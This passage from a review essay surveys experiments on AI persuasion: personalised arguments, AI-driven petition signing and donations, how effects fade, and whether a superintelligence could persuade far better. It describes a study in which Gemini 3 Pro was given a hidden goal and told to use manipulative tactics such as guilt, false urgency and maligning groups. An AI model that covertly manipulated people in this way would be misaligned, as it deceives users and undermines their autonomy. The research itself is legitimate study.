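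The type of personal data also matters. Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, asked 240 people to rank three similarly promising drug-company stocks, discuss them with an AI and rank them again. The AI argued for a ranking that the researchers had assigned in advance, whatever the participant thought. It always used the same evidence, but for some participants it framed this around their values and circumstances. This framing doubled the odds of moving further towards the AI's ranking (95% confidence interval 1.23 to 3.38) and raised the share of people who reconsidered their ranking from 35% to 59%. Matching the AI's style to the participant's personality had no reliable effect.

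Participants noticed the tailoring and felt more influenced by it, but they did not rate the AI as more trustworthy or more correct. So people may be aware of an AI's influence and still follow its advice.

Yazan and colleagues got the opposite result with 407 people, who had to decide whether to approve a budget for a flood barrier in a fictional city. To personalize its arguments, their AI explained them using people's jobs, studies or hobbies, and told people it was doing so. The most persuasive version was neutral in tone and used no personal information. The results probably differ because someone's values affect which investment suits them, while a hobby such as gardening has little to do with whether a city needs a flood barrier.

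A persuader with a poor model of someone may do better with a generic appeal than a tailored one. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), personalised appeals raised more money for charity than generic ones in one of two experiments, but appeals tailored to the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones in both.

Training a model to use personal data could help too, but when Hackenburg and colleagues tried this in 2025, they still gained less than a point. So a lack of training cannot be the only reason other studies found little benefit.

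Results from advertising are also mixed. Yeo, Chu and Li (2025), in *How persuasive is personalized advertising?*, reviewed 53 experiments and found that personalised advertisements were generally more effective than generic ones. But *How Persuasive Are LLMs in the Wild?*, which tested AI-written advertisements on Meta's platforms, found that tailoring them to demographic groups did not significantly increase engagement. Meta's system also helps decide who sees each advertisement, so the generic ones may already have reached receptive people.

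Pooling the studies of AI persuasion has not settled how much it depends on predicting the individual. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found almost no average difference between AI and human persuaders. Only one of the seven, the GPT-4 debate study, used personal data. The models were also older than those that have since beaten the debaters.

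### From opinions to actions

Getting someone to act is harder to measure than changing their opinion, and it may require different methods. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models ask 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another.

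The methods that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Across the 15 conditions of the first study, the two effects were almost uncorrelated (0.05). In the second study, giving information about the issue was the least effective of eight strategies for getting signatures, though it added 16.2 points. Helping people plan how they would act added 21.2 points, and letting the model mix all the methods as it went along added 23.7. Adapting to the individual may explain some of the small difference between those last two results.

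The effect on signing was also concentrated among people who already supported the cause. The AI mostly got them to act on views they held, which is a much weaker power than getting people to act against their interests.

Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues tested manipulation more directly, with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants discussed a public policy, an investment or a food supplement with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of promoting one option. The researchers told one version of the model to use manipulative tactics and another, with the same goal, not to deceive anyone. A control group read cards with one-sided arguments instead.

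The researchers counted a belief as strengthened if someone moved further in the direction they already leaned, or from neutral towards the model's side. They counted it as flipped if the person crossed the midpoint of the scale to the model's side. They also measured actions. After discussing a policy, participants could agree to sign a petition and give up part of their payment as a donation. In the investment and supplement tasks, they could ask for professional advice or spend some of their payment. The charities, funds and supplements were invented, but participants did not know this when they decided.

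On public policy, both versions of the AI changed more beliefs than the cards did and persuaded more people to agree to sign, but neither brought in significantly more donations. On investments, both versions changed more beliefs and got more people to put money into their chosen strategy. The AI was least effective on supplements, where neither version had a significant effect on what people did.

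Another language model checked the policy conversations for eight manipulative tactics, such as appeals to guilt and false urgency. At least one appeared in 30.3% of replies from the version told to manipulate and 8.8% of replies from the other, but the two versions were about equally successful on policy. The version told to manipulate strengthened more beliefs about investments and flipped more beliefs about supplements, so more manipulation sometimes, but not consistently, went with more success.

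Appeals to fear or guilt may have backfired, since people were less likely to change their beliefs when the model used them. People were more likely to change their beliefs when the model maligned other groups or made them doubt their surroundings. These are only correlations, and a model might appeal to guilt because someone is already resisting.

The researchers left highly personalised manipulation for future work. Their results show that AI can influence people while using manipulative tactics, but they do not show whether predicting each person would make those tactics work better.

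### Fading effects and repeated contact

The effects on opinion fade, though not completely. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the experiments against human experts, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. The human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

Fading limits an AI's influence less when the AI talks to people more often. Suppose each conversation adds 10 points and 40% of the accumulated effect remains a month later. With one conversation a month, the effect would eventually reach 10/(1 − 0.4) = 16.7 points after each conversation and fall to 6.7 before the next. If the effect fades by the same proportion each week, about 81% remains after a week, so weekly conversations would raise the peak to about 52 points.

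The weekly figure is probably much too high, because persuasion seems to fade fastest at first and an AI would run out of new arguments. But the calculation shows why an assistant that people use every day could have more lasting influence than a campaign that reaches them once.

In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people asked an AI for advice about their relationships on five consecutive days. One version of the AI had access to their earlier conversations, another had their answers to a long questionnaire, and a third had no personal information. People felt closer to the AI and found it more useful as the days passed, but personalisation made no difference to either trend.

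After the first day, people were less willing to follow advice from the two personalised versions. The version with a memory had nothing to remember yet, so its instructions to personalise may have put people off. The version that used the questionnaire gradually caught up. People also revealed more about themselves each day, and this rose fastest with the version that had a memory. Long contact could therefore help an AI predict someone, even if five days was too short for the extra information to make it more persuasive.

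### Whether a far better model of each person would matter

The small benefit of personal data has two possible explanations. People may respond to much the same arguments, so knowing the individual hardly helps, or current AI may be bad at predicting which argument will work on whom. A superintelligence could overcome only the second problem.

Suppose an AI chooses among 12 arguments that are equally persuasive on average. For any one person, some work better than others, and these differences have a standard deviation of σ points. If the AI's predictions of the differences have a correlation of *r* with the truth, choosing the most promising argument for each person gains it, on average,

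1.63 × *r* × σ.

The highest of 12 random draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.63. A gain of 0.43 points would result if the AI predicted perfectly but people's reactions barely differed (σ = 0.26), or if σ were 2.6 and the AI's predictions had a correlation of only 0.1 with their actual reactions. Better prediction would add nothing in the first case, but in the second a perfect predictor would gain 4.3 points, and roughly double that if it chose from 1,000 arguments instead of 12.

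The experiments with digital twins showed that current models predict individuals poorly, which supports the view that a superintelligence could do much better. It might also invent arguments that no one has tried, and a widely used assistant could learn from far more than 56,283 conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues think their method of choosing replies could be improved, because it compared only drafts that followed the same strategy. With long contact, an AI could also see which attempts failed and correct them.

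The opposing view is that people resist influence more strongly when more is at stake. The donation experiments partly test Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI will not be meaningfully better than trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. AI persuaded people to give 14.7 pence more of a £1 bonus to Save the Children than professional fundraisers did, but the effect on a new donation was undetectable about four and a half months later. The prediction could still be right, because giving a few pence to a children's charity is hardly against the donor's interests, and nobody has shown that AI is better than a skilled fraudster at talking people out of their savings.

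People's attention also limits how much AI can persuade them. The researchers paid participants to have these conversations, and most people will not spend ten minutes discussing politics with a machine for free. This is a good reason to doubt that political chatbots will convert whole populations, but a weaker reason to doubt the influence of assistants that people already consult about their health, money and relationships.

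Two equally persuasive AIs arguing opposite sides to the same person could also cancel out some of each other's influence. This protects people only if they hear both sides, and the company that runs a popular assistant can decide which positions it will argue for. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, people read an expert assessment before the AI argued against it. Most of those who had approved the experts' budget then rejected it, whether or not the AI tailored its answers. However, the AI argued last, and participants had no personal stake in the budget because the city was fictional.

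Knowing that an AI wrote an argument may not help people resist it much either. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* reports that such labels made little difference, but adds that they might matter more for messages aimed at the individual.

A better experiment would vary how much information the same AI gets about each person, from none to months of records, while keeping the evidence and the number of claims the same. It would first test how well the AI predicts each person's reactions, and it would give the AI somebody else's records for one group. If persuasion rose as the predictions improved, and the gain disappeared when the records belonged to the wrong person, that would favour the view that a superintelligence could be far more persuasive. If the predictions improved but persuasion stayed the same, that would suggest people's reactions differ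 too little for better prediction to help.

The experiment should also run for months, include a rival AI arguing the other side, and have the AI ask people to do something they had said beforehand they did not want to do. If the AI still persuaded them, then people's resistance, the fading of persuasion over time and competition between AIs would offer much less protection than the sceptics expect. Researchers could test this only with small stakes, because they cannot ethically let an AI talk people into serious harm.
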